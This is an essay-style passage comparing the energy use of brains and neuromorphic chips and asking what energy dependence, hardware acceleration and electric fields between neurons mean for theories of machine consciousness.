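Brains and neuromorphic chips are both efficient, in that they use little energy for the work they do. Living things also depend on energy, because without a continuing supply they cease to exist. A quartz watch runs for years on a tiny battery and is still a watch when the battery is flat, whereas a hummingbird burns energy very fast for its size and soon dies if it can't feed. The case for neuromorphic hardware rests largely on efficiency, but biological views of consciousness have more to do with this dependence on energy.

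### What the brain spends

The human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses 20 per cent of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts, so the brain's share is about 20 watts. Brain cells use glucose and oxygen to make ATP, a small molecule that powers most of the cell's machinery. Much of the ATP goes to pumps that move ions back across the cell membrane after they flow through it.

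*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, a classic 2001 estimate, assigns 47 per cent of the energy to spikes and 34 per cent to the effects of the transmitter glutamate on receiving cells. The resting potential takes 13 per cent and the recycling of glutamate 3 per cent. On these figures, spikes use so much energy that a brain should keep at most 15 per cent of its neurons active at once. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, revises the budget. Measurements show that spikes use much less energy than the 2001 estimate, while the recycling of transmitter packets at synapses may use more.

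The energy used by one spike can be calculated from the charge it moves. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* does this for a neuron with a capacitance of 150 picofarads. Raising the voltage by 100 millivolts takes at least 94 million sodium ions. The calculation multiplies this by four because potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in. The neuron's pumps use one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions they remove, which comes to 125 million ATP molecules. Sending the spike along the axon accounts for about three quarters of the energy it uses, so the total is about 500 million.

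*Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* puts the energy supplied by one ATP at about 20 kT, where kT is the energy scale of random thermal motion. At body temperature, the spike therefore uses about 43 picojoules. If sodium entry is only 25 per cent above the minimum, as the 2025 review reports, the spike uses about 13 picojoules.

Comparing the brain with chips requires an estimate of the energy used per synapse for each spike. If 100 billion neurons each fire about once a second, the brain's 20 watts comes to 200 picojoules per spike, including the energy it uses for everything else. If each spike reaches 10,000 synapses, that is 0.02 picojoules (20 femtojoules) per synapse.

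### What chips spend

*EdgeSpike* (2026) gives the energy needed to add one synaptic input as 8.1 picojoules on Loihi 2 and 11.4 on SpiNNaker2, roughly 400 and 570 times the brain's figure. Analog arrays come closer to the brain. IBM's 64-core phase-change chip uses about 0.4 picojoules per operation in the mode used for image recognition, or 0.8 for a multiplication and an addition together.

The digital chips use much more energy moving data than doing arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives about 20 femtojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers, which is also the rough figure for a synapse in the brain. Fetching the two numbers from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, about 64,000 times as much. Neuromorphic chips with memory beside the arithmetic circuits still have to read weights and send addresses.

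The energy a chip uses per synaptic event also varies with the workload, so a figure for a chip means little without the task it was measured on. *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker* (2018) compares SpiNNaker with a conventional computer cluster on a full-scale model of a small piece of cortex. SpiNNaker used 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event and the cluster used 5.8. In an earlier experiment with simpler networks, a SpiNNaker board used about 20 nanojoules per event, some 300 times less.

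Researchers have measured energy savings with Loihi 2 on several tasks. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compares it with the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer with a graphics processor, at removing noise from sound in real time. Loihi 2 was at least three times as energy-efficient, but it used 8-bit weights while the Jetson used 32-bit numbers, and the researchers accept that a better Jetson program might do well. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), a network kept learning from new examples, and Loihi 2 used less energy than an Nvidia Orin device running with 32-bit and 16-bit numbers.

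*Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 used much less energy than a graphics processor for sparse coding, but was slower. In sparse coding, a network describes an image with as few stored features as possible. The comparison counted only dynamic energy, which is the energy each device uses above its idle level.

Processing inputs in batches can also change the measured energy efficiency. In *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025), the task was to classify spoken digits. One recording at a time never fully occupied the Jetson's graphics processor, and processing many together cut its energy per recording by a factor of up to 20. A server with thousands of users can batch its inputs this way, but a hearing aid can't because it has only one stream of sound.

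A spiking network has no energy advantage on hardware built for dense arithmetic. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking language model with a GPT-2 model of similar size on the same graphics processor. The spiking model used roughly 2,848 millijoules per token, compared with 905 for GPT-2, mainly because it was four times slower.

### When a conventional network is as cheap

Sparse events save energy because the chip doesn't have to fetch the weights of a silent neuron's outgoing connections. In a layer where 1,000 inputs each connect to all 1,000 outputs, a conventional network that processes every input fetches a million weights. If a tenth of the inputs spike, a spiking network fetches 100,000.

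But a single spike carries little information, so many spiking networks represent a number by counting spikes over several steps. With four steps at the same rate, the layer fetches 400,000 weights, unless the chip can store each fetched weight and reuse it in later steps. Units in conventional networks often output zero too, because of their nonlinear functions. If 80 per cent of the inputs are zero and the hardware skips them, the conventional layer fetches only 200,000 weights.

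Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, systematically compare the energy efficiency of spiking and conventional networks. A neuron that can spike up to T times has T + 1 possible outputs, which a conventional unit can represent with log₂(T + 1) bits, rounded up. For example, when T is 5, the six possible outputs fit in three bits. They therefore pair each spiking network with a conventional network that has the same connections and output precision.

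Moving a bit as part of a spike also takes more energy than moving it in an ordinary data stream, because each spike needs an address and separate routing. Yan and colleagues assume 3 picojoules per bit for spikes, based on Loihi, and 0.25 for the stream. They calculate that a spiking network running for five time steps uses less energy than a non-spiking one only if fewer than 5.7 per cent of its inputs spike at each step.

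They then put spike rates from real networks into their energy model. One was VGG16, an image-recognition network, run on a set of small pictures called CIFAR-10. Its spiking version used 0.987 times as much energy as its non-spiking twin with three steps, 1.406 times as much with five, and 2.243 times as much with seven. The three-step network was about 82 per cent accurate and the five-step one about 92 per cent, so the spiking network roughly matched its twin's energy use only where both were much less accurate. These ratios come from a model of the hardware and could change with a different chip.

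*All in one timestep* (2025) also concludes that spiking networks save energy on digital hardware mainly by having few spikes, and hardly at all by replacing multiplication with addition. *STEP* (2025) finds that a spiking version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, uses slightly less energy for arithmetic than a transformer with low-precision numbers, but more energy overall once memory access is included. Spike counts can also be a misleading measure of total energy use. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) estimates only the energy used by the spikes themselves and warns that storing weights and communicating between cores can account for most of the total.

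*Towards an Expressivity-Normalized Energy-Demand Comparison of ANNs, RNNs, and SNNs* (Kranzlmüller, Esser and Kutyniok, 2026) is more favourable to spiking networks. It divides each network's energy by a measure of how complicated a function the network could represent, and finds that conventional networks are then more efficient only under particular conditions. The measure is the logarithm of the largest number of regions into which the network could divide its possible inputs. With w neurons in each layer, this number is at most 2^(Tw) for a spiking network that runs for T steps and 2^(Lw) for a conventional one with L layers. If T is 100 and L is 5, the spiking network could use almost 20 times as much energy and still count as more efficient.

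The measure relies on theoretical maximums, though. Kranzlmüller and colleagues counted the regions that small networks actually produced and found that the number grew considerably faster with width in the conventional network. Yan and colleagues' twins are also more relevant in practice, because they compare the energy needed for the same job at nearly the same accuracy. Spiking chips can save energy when events are rare and inputs arrive one at a time, but using spikes doesn't by itself make a network efficient.

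### How the energy supply shapes neurons

The need to save energy has affected the signals neurons use. When a spike's inward sodium current and outward potassium current overlap, their effects on the voltage cancel, but the cell must still use energy to pump all the ions back. Using computer models, Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues showed in *Action Potential Energy Efficiency Varies Among Neuron Types in Vertebrates and Invertebrates* (2010) that changing this overlap can raise a spike's energy use more than tenfold. Several of their mammalian models used close to the minimum energy, although biologists had long thought spikes wasteful because of calculations for the squid's giant axon.

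*Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* describes how fibres in the rat hippocampus signal efficiently. Their sodium current dies away quickly and their potassium current starts late, so the two overlap little. In fruit-fly photoreceptors, the lack of one type of potassium channel nearly doubles the energy needed to signal. Ion channel properties that a simple neuron model leaves out can therefore greatly affect how much energy a signal uses.

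In his talk with Aru, Milinkovic also links the graded signals of non-spiking neurons to scarce energy, saying that they reduce metabolic energy use. The evidence for this is mixed. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* reports that graded signals in the blowfly's retina use at least as much energy as spikes, although they can transmit information at higher rates. The cells may use graded signals because they need this capacity, despite the energy it requires.

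A neuron's energy supply might cause some of its spikes. Neurons often fire without any obvious input, which seems wasteful. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023) propose in *Metabolically regulated spiking could serve neuronal energy homeostasis* that some of these spikes protect the cell by using up surplus energy.

Their explanation starts in the mitochondria, which make most of a neuron's ATP. Electrons pass along a chain of proteins there, releasing energy that turns ADP, the used form of ATP, back into ATP. A quiet neuron uses little ATP, so ADP runs short. The chain then stalls, and electrons escape from it and form reactive oxygen species, which can damage the cell. Very heavy demand also produces these molecules, so moderate demand is safest. A muscle cell can store surplus fuel, but neurons have no known long-term reserves and need ATP ready for sudden bursts of input. A spike helps because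 the pumps that restore the ions afterwards turn ATP into ADP, which lets the chain move again.

Chintaluri and Vogels support the idea with models of increasing detail. One reproduces the behaviour of fruit-fly neurons that help put the animal to sleep. In these neurons, reactive oxygen alters a potassium channel and the cells fire more. Another is a network of 10,000 neurons whose excitability depends on their energy state. When outside input stopped, the network's activity died away, but metabolic spikes soon restarted and sustained it.

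The evidence from real neurons is mostly indirect. When Chintaluri and Vogels wrote, researchers had seen quiet cells of other types produce more reactive oxygen, but had never observed this in neurons. They propose a direct test on Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum that fire spontaneously. They predict that silencing these cells with an electric current would raise their ATP and reactive oxygen and make them die sooner. If they're right, spiking can help maintain a neuron as well as signal to other cells, whereas a neuron on a digital chip saves energy by staying silent and isn't harmed by it.

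### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making, for a system that continually produces the parts that produce it. A cell is the standard example. Its enzymes extract energy from food, and the cell uses that energy to build more enzymes and renew its membrane, which keeps the enzymes close enough together to react. The cell replaces proteins as they wear out, so after a while it has the same organisation but largely different material.

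If a neuron loses its energy supply, its ion pumps stop first. Sodium leaks in, potassium leaks out, and the resting potential disappears. The cell can no longer control its contents or replace damaged parts, and it soon dies. A chip that loses power stops computing and loses any neuron states held in volatile memory, but its factory-made transistors and wires stay intact without electricity.

An autopoietic system must make and repair itself, as well as depend on energy. A candle flame needs fuel and air, and its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it builds no machinery and isn't considered alive. Some organisms can also survive with almost no metabolism. Tardigrades, microscopic animals that live in moss, can dry out, almost stop metabolising, and revive when they get wet. Chips therefore differ from organisms in how their structure is produced and maintained, not simply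 in surviving being switched off. A revived tardigrade resumes making and repairing itself, which a chip never does.

Seth ties consciousness to life, so this difference could matter more to him than any energy saving. Someone who thinks only electrical dynamics matter might regard the upkeep as a support system, like the power station that supplies a computer.

### Whether energy limits are part of the computation

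Milinkovic and Aru take a position between these two. They don't require a living cell, but they call energy limits "constitutive" of neural computation, so a larger energy supply would not simply make the same computation run faster. Milinkovic argues that a brain lacks the energy to maintain separate levels like a computer's software and hardware, so it has to use the same processes for several purposes and at several scales, which ties the levels together. In his essay for Research in Estonia, he concludes that in brains "the algorithm is the substrate". He asks for computation grounded in metabolism "or more generally energetically", which leaves room for a machine without cells.

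The inference from scarce energy to entangled levels is doubtful. Engineers design mobile phones under tight power limits but still keep software separate from hardware. Milinkovic could reply that engineers accept the extra energy use because they want the same program to run on many devices, and that evolution had no such aim. Even then, scarcity would only explain why brains have their present organisation, and would not be part of that organisation.

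The neurologist Steven Novella makes a related objection in *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025). He accepts that energy constrains the brain and that a full understanding of the brain has to include this, but he thinks the constraint may be incidental to consciousness. An AI might face other physical limits, or practically none, and he doesn't see why that would affect whether it could be conscious. He agrees with Milinkovic and Aru that the brain mixes discrete and continuous processes and has no separate software, so he can accept most of their account of how brains work without accepting energy as a condition for experience.

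In a thought experiment, a neuron's pumps could run on an unlimited outside energy supply while its channels and voltages behaved exactly as before. If experience stayed the same, a present shortage of energy would not be necessary for it, although past shortages might have shaped the channels. If experience changed, someone would have to explain how the energy source changed it while the electrical activity stayed the same. Milinkovic and Aru could object that this case is impossible because a neuron's energy supply and activity constantly affect each other. Chintaluri and Vogels's proposal would support them, since metabolic spikes would serve no purpose in a neuron with unlimited energy and no mitochondria to protect. But that shows only that metabolism affects which spikes occur, and Novella already accepts that it affects how brains work.

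### What a dependent chip would need

Every chip needs power to run, but Milinkovic doesn't count this as the right kind of dependence. In a stronger kind, the power supply would affect what the chip computes.

A model can represent such a link without having it. *Unveiling the role of local metabolic constraints* (2025) gives each neuron in a spiking network its own simulated ATP level, A, which obeys

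dA/dt = K(A_H − A) + A_B − C

Here A_H is the neuron's target level, K sets how strongly production responds to a shortage, A_B is baseline production, and C is consumption by spikes, synaptic inputs and upkeep. On an ordinary computer, A is a number that can fall to zero while the circuits calculating it remain fully powered.

An engineer could make the link physical by powering each neuron circuit from a small capacitor that recharged through a resistor. The stored charge would then follow an equation of the same form, and a neuron that fired often would drain its supply and have to slow down. This could at least partly meet Milinkovic and Aru's demand for energetic grounding, but an empty capacitor would not destroy the circuit.

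Energy supply affects what battery-powered devices do less than it affects what organisms do. A phone may slow its processor when the battery is low, but it usually performs the same calculations. Devices that harvest energy from light, heat or vibration are more like organisms in this respect. A small sensor may have to wait until it has collected enough charge, take one reading, and stop again, so the supply determines when it acts and how much it can do. However, designers try to make these interruptions harmless by having the device save its state in memory that keeps its contents without power, then resume where it left off. The better this works, the less the device resembles an organism that has to keep itself going.

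| System | When the energy supply stops | When the supply returns |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Ion differences run down and the cell soon dies | Recovers only after a short interruption |
| Candle flame | Goes out | Needs relighting |
| Digital spiking chip | Loses neuron states held in ordinary memory; circuits remain | Reloads its data and runs again |
| Phase-change memory array | Keeps its weights, apart from slow drift | Runs again |
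| Energy-harvesting sensor | Saves its state and stops | Continues from the saved state |

Some hardware spends energy on preserving itself, but only in a limited way. Ordinary computer memory stores bits as charge that leaks away within a second or so, so a circuit has to keep rewriting them. The rewriting preserves the pattern of charge, but the chip itself would last without it. In mortal computation, what a device has learned can't be separated from that particular device. This would make damage to the hardware more serious, but the device still wouldn't have to rebuild itself. A robot that finds its own charging station gets energy through its own activity, as an animal does, but its body also lasts if it fails to recharge.

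A chip would depend on energy as a cell does only if it used that energy to replace the parts that compute and the parts that collect energy, and fell apart when it stopped doing so. Energy-harvesting devices meet none of these requirements. Views differ on whether they need to. Milinkovic and Aru's view could accept a machine that lasts without rebuilding itself, provided its energy supply shapes its activity at every level, but a view that requires life would exclude it.

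## Running faster or slower than a brain

The analog neurons on the BrainScaleS-2 chip run about a thousand times faster than living neurons, a ratio called the chip's acceleration factor. This speed creates a practical problem, because a body and its surroundings don't speed up with the chip. It also raises the philosophical question of what would happen to an experience that lasts an hour in a person if a machine could have it and went through the same activity in 3.6 seconds.

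### Why analog neurons can be fast

A neuron's time constant is its capacitance divided by its leak conductance, C/g, so a smaller capacitance or a larger leak conductance shortens it. A living neuron with a capacitance of 150 picofarads and a time constant of 20 milliseconds has a leak conductance of 7.5 nanosiemens. A BrainScaleS-2 neuron has a capacitance of at most about 2.47 picofarads, roughly 1/61 of the living neuron's. At that capacitance, a leak conductance of about 124 nanosiemens, 16.5 times the living neuron's, would give a time constant of 20 microseconds.

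Circuits on this scale naturally run faster than the brain, and engineers have to work to slow them down to its speed, as they did on DYNAP-SE2 by using tiny leak currents.

The membrane equation shows why the speed can change without changing anything else. In terms of C and g, it is

C dV/dt = −g (V − V_rest) + I

Suppose a chip has to go through the same voltages k times faster, so that whatever the neuron does at time t happens on the chip at time s = t/k. The voltage then changes k times as fast, so dV/ds = k dV/dt. Substituting this gives

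(C/k) dV/ds = −g (V − V_rest) + I

This is the original equation with a capacitance k times smaller. Multiplying both sides by k gives another way to get the same result, which is to keep the capacitance and raise the conductance and the input current:

C dV/ds = −k g (V − V_rest) + k I

Either way, V passes through the same values and reaches the threshold at the same points in the sequence, but every interval is k times shorter. Every other duration in the model has to shrink by the same factor, including the fading of synaptic inputs, the refractory period and the delays between neurons. If the membrane sped up but the synapses did not, the network's behavior would change, not just its speed. Real chips only approximate uniform scaling because their circuits vary even after calibration.

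On hardware that runs 1,000 times faster than the brain, a time constant of 20 milliseconds becomes 20 microseconds and a 40-hertz rhythm becomes a 40-kilohertz one. The first BrainScaleS system ran 10,000 times faster than the brain, so 1 microsecond on it corresponds to 10 milliseconds in a living network, according to Schmitt and colleagues.

| System | Speed compared with life | A 20 ms time constant takes | An hour of modelled activity takes |
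|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS, first generation | 10,000 times faster | 2 microseconds | 0.36 seconds |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 1,000 times faster | 20 microseconds | 3.6 seconds |
| DYNAP-SE2 | The same | 20 milliseconds | 1 hour |
| SpiNNaker, running a cortex model in 2018 | About 20 times slower | 400 milliseconds | 20 hours |

The speed is useful for studying learning. In *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware*, Atoui, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) point out that lasting changes in synapses develop over several hours, which makes them slow to simulate. Eight hours of such changes would take 29 seconds on BrainScaleS-2.

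Large software simulations have often run slower than real time. The 2018 comparison of SpiNNaker with a computer cluster used a model of a small piece of cortex with about 80,000 neurons. SpiNNaker ran it about 20 times slower than real time, and the cluster ran it about 3 times slower at best. Faster programs have since run the same model in real time, but adding neurons or biological detail gives the processors more work. An analog network doesn't slow down as it grows, because each neuron has its own circuit.

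An acceleration factor compares a circuit only with the simplified neuron it models. In *Fast Thinking*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1987) considered the possibility that molecules inside a neuron do part of its information processing. A simulation that had to include those molecules might never keep up with the living cell. Dennett thought this unlikely, and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told him that chemical signals diffuse too slowly for a neuron to exploit the speed of its molecules. If both were wrong, a thousandfold acceleration of the membrane equation would be weak evidence of how fast a machine could do everything a neuron does.

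### What does not speed up

Spikes need time to travel between chips. On BrainScaleS-2 the delay is about a microsecond. At a speedup of 1,000, this represents about 1 millisecond of biological time, which is plausible for neurons, but at 10,000 it would represent 10 milliseconds, half of a typical time constant. The final limit is the speed of light, which is still far off. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky note that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, half a millionth of the speed of light. They infer that a machine the size of a brain could in principle run a million times faster.

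Digital parts of an analog chip can also fall behind. Atoui and colleagues wanted to reproduce a learning rule that software simulations update every 0.2 milliseconds of biological time. On BrainScaleS-2 that interval shrinks to 0.2 microseconds, which is too short for the chip's processors. They found that updates were needed at least every 100 microseconds, and preferably every 50, to give the right behaviour. So they moved the fastest part of the rule, which tracks calcium, into an analog circuit and left the slower parts to the processors.

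Interacting with the outside world is a bigger obstacle to running faster than a brain. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second produces one every 17 milliseconds, which is equivalent to 17 seconds for a network running a thousand times faster than a brain. A membrane with a time constant of 20 microseconds loses all trace of one picture long before the next arrives. If a motor needs half a second to move a robot's arm, the equivalent delay for the network is about eight minutes.

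Engineers can avoid this by simulating the world too. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (Billaudelle, Stradmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of 18 neurons on BrainScaleS-2, based on the part of a bee's brain that helps it find its way home. A virtual bee wandered at random for 50 milliseconds, and then the network steered it back to its nest. The whole flight took 200 milliseconds, which represents 200 seconds for a bee. The neurons fired about 30,000 times a second, compared with about 30 in an insect, and the network exchanged signals with its virtual body every 100 microseconds. The network could run a thousand times faster than a bee's brain because a processor on the same chip simulated the bee's senses, movements and surroundings at the same accelerated speed.

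### Would an hour still last an hour?

Nobody has shown that any such network has experiences. But suppose that one running at the brain's speed did, and that it spent an hour in constant pain. If engineers ran it and its simulated surroundings 1,000 times faster, the same spikes would occur in the same order, and the episode would take 3.6 seconds.

One answer is that duration follows internal events, so the network still has an hour of pain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an "upload", a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain, and assume that it is conscious. If it ran a thousand times faster than the brain, one second would correspond to about 17 minutes for the upload, and it could finish the newspaper and send a few emails before a dropped mug landed. They contrast this with a stimulant drug, which may make time seem longer but probably hardly changes the speed of the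 brain's basic processes. They propose that when the duration of an experience matters morally, the relevant duration is subjective. They say explicitly that they do not argue for this principle.

The psychology of time offers some support for this view. In a standard model that Arstila (2017) describes, people estimate a duration by counting pulses from an internal pacemaker. The accelerated network's pacemaker would tick a thousand times faster, so the network would reach the same count and judge that an hour had passed. But in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2025) distinguishes judged duration from felt duration. Someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five is no better off. So the pulse count can't show how long the pain felt, let alone how bad it was.

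Mogensen considers two theories of felt duration. According to one, time seems slow when a person's thoughts run unusually fast compared with the events around them, which would explain why people in car accidents report that everything slowed down. On this theory, how time feels to the network depends on what it is connected to. In its accelerated world, thoughts and events keep their usual ratio, so time feels normal. If engineers connected it to a real camera instead, the world would seem slow. Mogensen doubts that this ratio could by itself make a pain better or worse, and the example supports him, since changing the input need not change the pain.

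According to the other theory, experience comes in separate frames, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. At ten frames a second, an hour contains 36,000. The accelerated network would have the same 36,000 in 3.6 seconds, so its pain would feel as long as an hour of pain. Mogensen objects that a mind could be continuous, with no frames to count. If its whole uninterrupted pain counted as one frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse than one second, which is absurd. The objection matters for analog neurons because nothing in their circuits divides time into frames, although a network of them might still produce discrete perceptions.

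### The case for clock time

Mogensen thinks clock time may be the right measure of how much a pain matters. The main argument against this view also uses a simulation. Someone records all the neural activity in a woman's life and replays it on computers at different speeds, in an hour or over decades. Assuming the simulations are conscious, each life feels the same from the inside, so it seems each must contain the same amount of good and bad experience.

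He replies with a simpler case. One mind feels a constant pain for one second, and another feels the same pain for two. Neither has any memory beyond the last few milliseconds. Each moment t of the shorter pain can be paired with the moment 2t of the longer one, and neither mind could tell the paired moments apart. Yet the two-second pain is surely worse, so experiences that are indistinguishable in this sense can differ in how bad they are. If clock time is the right measure, the network's hour of pain at normal speed is a thousand times worse than the 3.6-second version.

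This is a good reply to the argument from indistinguishability, but it doesn't show that clock time is the right measure. If the same machinery produces both pains at the same speed, the two-second pain also involves twice as many internal events, so someone who counts events would agree that it is worse. The accelerated network separates the two measures because both runs contain exactly the same spikes at different speeds, and it is much less obvious that the slower run is worse.

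Geoffrey Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, draws a different conclusion from the same kind of pairing. He thinks a stream of experience is a series of brief experiences. Each can present events as longer or shorter, but the series as a whole has no felt length of its own. On this view, five minutes and fifteen minutes of constant pain feel the same from moment to moment and differ only in how long they seem in retrospect. He admits that this conflicts with common sense and makes it hard to say how much pain anyone has had. There might then be no good answer to whether the accelerated network suffered for an hour or for 3.6 seconds.

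The case for using clock time is stronger for analog hardware than for digital. A commenter on Mogensen's *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights* noted that a computer with a slower clock waits longer between steps but passes signals along at the same speed, and the waits may matter no more than a period of unconsciousness. This is a strong objection to using clock time if the simulation runs on a digital chip like TrueNorth, where the stored voltages don't change between steps. It doesn't apply to analog neurons, because their voltages would still change continuously in a slower version, only more slowly.

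### Whether experience needs a particular speed

Another possibility is that the accelerated network feels nothing because experience needs processes that take a certain time. In *Mind and Baud Rate*, the philosopher Peter Suber (1989) imagines a knob that slows all the electrical and chemical signals in a brain. He asks whether the mind would stop suddenly at some point, fade gradually, or carry on at a slower pace. He also asks whether the critical speed, if the mind did stop suddenly, would be a constant of nature or depend on something physical, such as the distance between the parts. The same questions apply to speeding the signals up.

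Suber compares the mind with air pressure, which depends on the speed of molecules. When the air in a balloon cools, its molecules slow down and the balloon shrinks, because the air outside keeps pushing as hard as before. The shrinking therefore depends on the molecules' speed relative to something else. Anyone who thinks experience requires, say, 40 cycles per second has to explain why the second is the relevant unit.

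Dennett also thinks speed is essential to having a mind, but only relative to the environment. He compares two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. The fast one can guide a body through the world, so it may literally be a mind while the slow one is not. He says that slowing down the outside world would help the slow machine just as much, and denies that speed itself creates "some mysterious emergent effect". By this standard, acceleration does not count against the network having a mind as long as its simulated world is sped up equally. In an ordinary robot, the network could fail because it is too fast, since the effect of each input on its neurons would fade before the next one arrived.

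### What survives acceleration

Uniform acceleration preserves the order of events, the ratios between their timescales, and synchrony. At a thousandfold speedup, two spikes 1 millisecond apart become 1 microsecond apart, which is still a twentieth of the receiving neuron's time constant, so the neuron adds them up as before. A rhythm with five cycles for each cycle of a slower one still has five. Milinkovic and Aru's hybrid computation requires pulses and continuous voltages that influence each other, and Buonomano requires continuous time. Neither requirement depends on speed. Milinkovic also says that for the brain, computational time is physical time. This ties the computation to the timing of a physical process, and computation in an accelerated analog circuit is tied to physical timing in the same way.

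Some requirements don't specify whether time is measured by the clock or by the network's own dynamics. Under Bennett's Arpeggio principle, the ingredients of a unified experience must occur within the same short window. If the window lasts a tenth of a second by the clock, the accelerated network fits 100 seconds' worth of activity into it, and events that would have belonged to many separate experiences might belong to one. If the network's own dynamics set the length of the window, the acceleration doesn't change which events fall within it.

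Chemistry is harder to accelerate. As a rule of thumb, biochemical reactions go two or three times faster when the temperature rises by 10 degrees Celsius, so a thousandfold speedup would take a rise of 60 to 100 degrees, which would kill the cell. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance, so making it a thousand times shorter would require distances about 32 times smaller. A chip avoids these limits by replacing the chemistry with circuits, as Atoui and colleagues did with calcium. Someone who thinks the chemistry itself matters, as Block suggests it might, therefore has a physical reason to expect experience to have a typical speed. Citing a rate of 40 cycles per second does not by itself provide such a reason.

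Relative to a network running a thousand times faster than a brain, a heart that beats once a second would beat about once every 17 minutes. Any view on which experience depends on constant exchange with a living body would therefore count against the accelerated network having experience. If a brain could run a thousand times faster and each spike took the same energy, it would also need 20 kilowatts instead of 20 watts.

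The electric field around a neuron comes from currents flowing through its surroundings, so its strength depends on how engineers speed the neuron up. If the surroundings stay the same, making the capacitance a thousand times smaller would leave the currents and the field as strong as before, while making the conductances and input currents a thousand times larger would make the field a thousand times stronger. The membrane equation gives the same voltages and spikes in both cases, but neighbouring neurons sensitive to the field could behave quite differently.

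## Electric fields and brain rhythms in tissue and silicon

Neurons lie in a salty fluid that conducts electricity, so each cell's currents slightly change the voltage around its neighbours. This influence, called ephaptic coupling, needs no synapse. If the effect is substantial in a living brain, brain rhythms depend partly on the fluid between cells, and a chip that copies only the connections omits that effect.

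### How currents become a field

When positive ions enter a dendrite at a synapse, an equal current leaves the cell elsewhere and returns through the fluid outside. The fluid resists this current slightly, so the fluid's voltage varies from place to place. The electric field is the rate at which that voltage changes with distance. *The origin of extracellular fields and currents* (Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch, 2012) identifies synaptic currents as the main source of the field, with spikes and other membrane currents also contributing.

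A single cell contributes very little. In a uniform conductor, a current I from a small source produces, at distance r, the voltage

V_e = I / (4π σ r)

where σ is the conductivity. With 0.276 siemens per metre, the figure that *The goo that binds us* gives for grey matter, a current of 1 nanoampere produces about 6 microvolts at a distance of 50 micrometres. The returning current produces a voltage of the opposite sign, so the cell's influence fades even faster than the formula suggests. But the contributions of many cells add up. Pyramidal cells, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, stand side by side with their long dendrites parallel, and when they receive input together their fields reinforce each other. *Weak Sinusoidal Electric Fields Entrain Spontaneous Ca Transients in the Dendritic Tufts* gives typical strengths of 0.5 millivolts per millimetre for gamma rhythms, 1.2 for the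 slow oscillations of deep sleep, and 2 to 4 for the theta rhythm of the hippocampus.

An electric field affects a neuron because the membrane potential is the inside voltage minus the outside voltage. If the outside voltage rises by 0.2 millivolts and the inside hardly changes, the membrane potential falls by almost 0.2 millivolts. On a long cell, the field moves one end closer to threshold and the other end further away, so the effect depends on the cell's orientation.

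Such small shifts can't make a resting neuron fire, but they can change the timing of a spike that was coming anyway. If synaptic input is raising the membrane potential by 10 millivolts over 100 milliseconds, an extra 0.5 millivolts makes the neuron fire 5 milliseconds earlier.

### Experiments on slices

Costas Anastassiou, Christof Koch and two colleagues tested in 2011 whether weak electric fields affect neurons in slices of rat cortex. They blocked the synapses with drugs, placed up to 12 fine electrodes in and around the cells, and passed a weak oscillating current through one electrode. The membrane potential of a nearby neuron oscillated with the current, by less than half a millivolt. The researchers then injected a steady current that made each of 25 neurons fire, typically two to four times a second. The field shifted the spikes towards one part of its cycle without adding any.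 This required a field of about 0.7 millivolts per millimetre at 1 hertz and more than 5 at 30 hertz. Closer To Truth cites the result as evidence that the brain's own activity can affect neurons through fields. In one test, the spikes of four neighbouring neurons all shifted towards the same part of the cycle, although the synapses between them were blocked.

Because an electrode produced that field, the experiment did not show how much tissue affects itself through its own field. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, used slices of ferret cortex that spontaneously alternate between active and silent periods, as the cortex does in deep sleep. According to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5 to 4 millivolts per millimetre shortened the silent periods, which sped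 up the rhythm. Oscillating fields near the rhythm's natural frequency made it more regular.

Fröhlich and McCormick then let the slice's own activity control the applied field in real time. A field that reinforced the tissue's own field made the activity more synchronised, and one of opposite polarity made it less so. In Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out*, the neuroscientist Ole Paulsen said the second result is the one that really shows that the natural field contributes. That result shows that the network is sensitive to fields of natural strength, but an opposing field might disrupt the rhythm by acting on the neurons directly, even if the tissue's own field had little effect.

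Chiang and colleagues (2019), in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically*, concluded that fields can start activity as well as adjust its timing. Slow waves in slices of mouse hippocampus travelled at about 0.1 metres per second, with or without working synapses and gap junctions (direct electrical connections between cells). Durand recounts in *Neural WiFi* that the group measured the field at one spot and applied an opposite field to hold it at zero, and the wave stopped there. When the researchers cut the slice completely in two, the wave still crossed if the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres.

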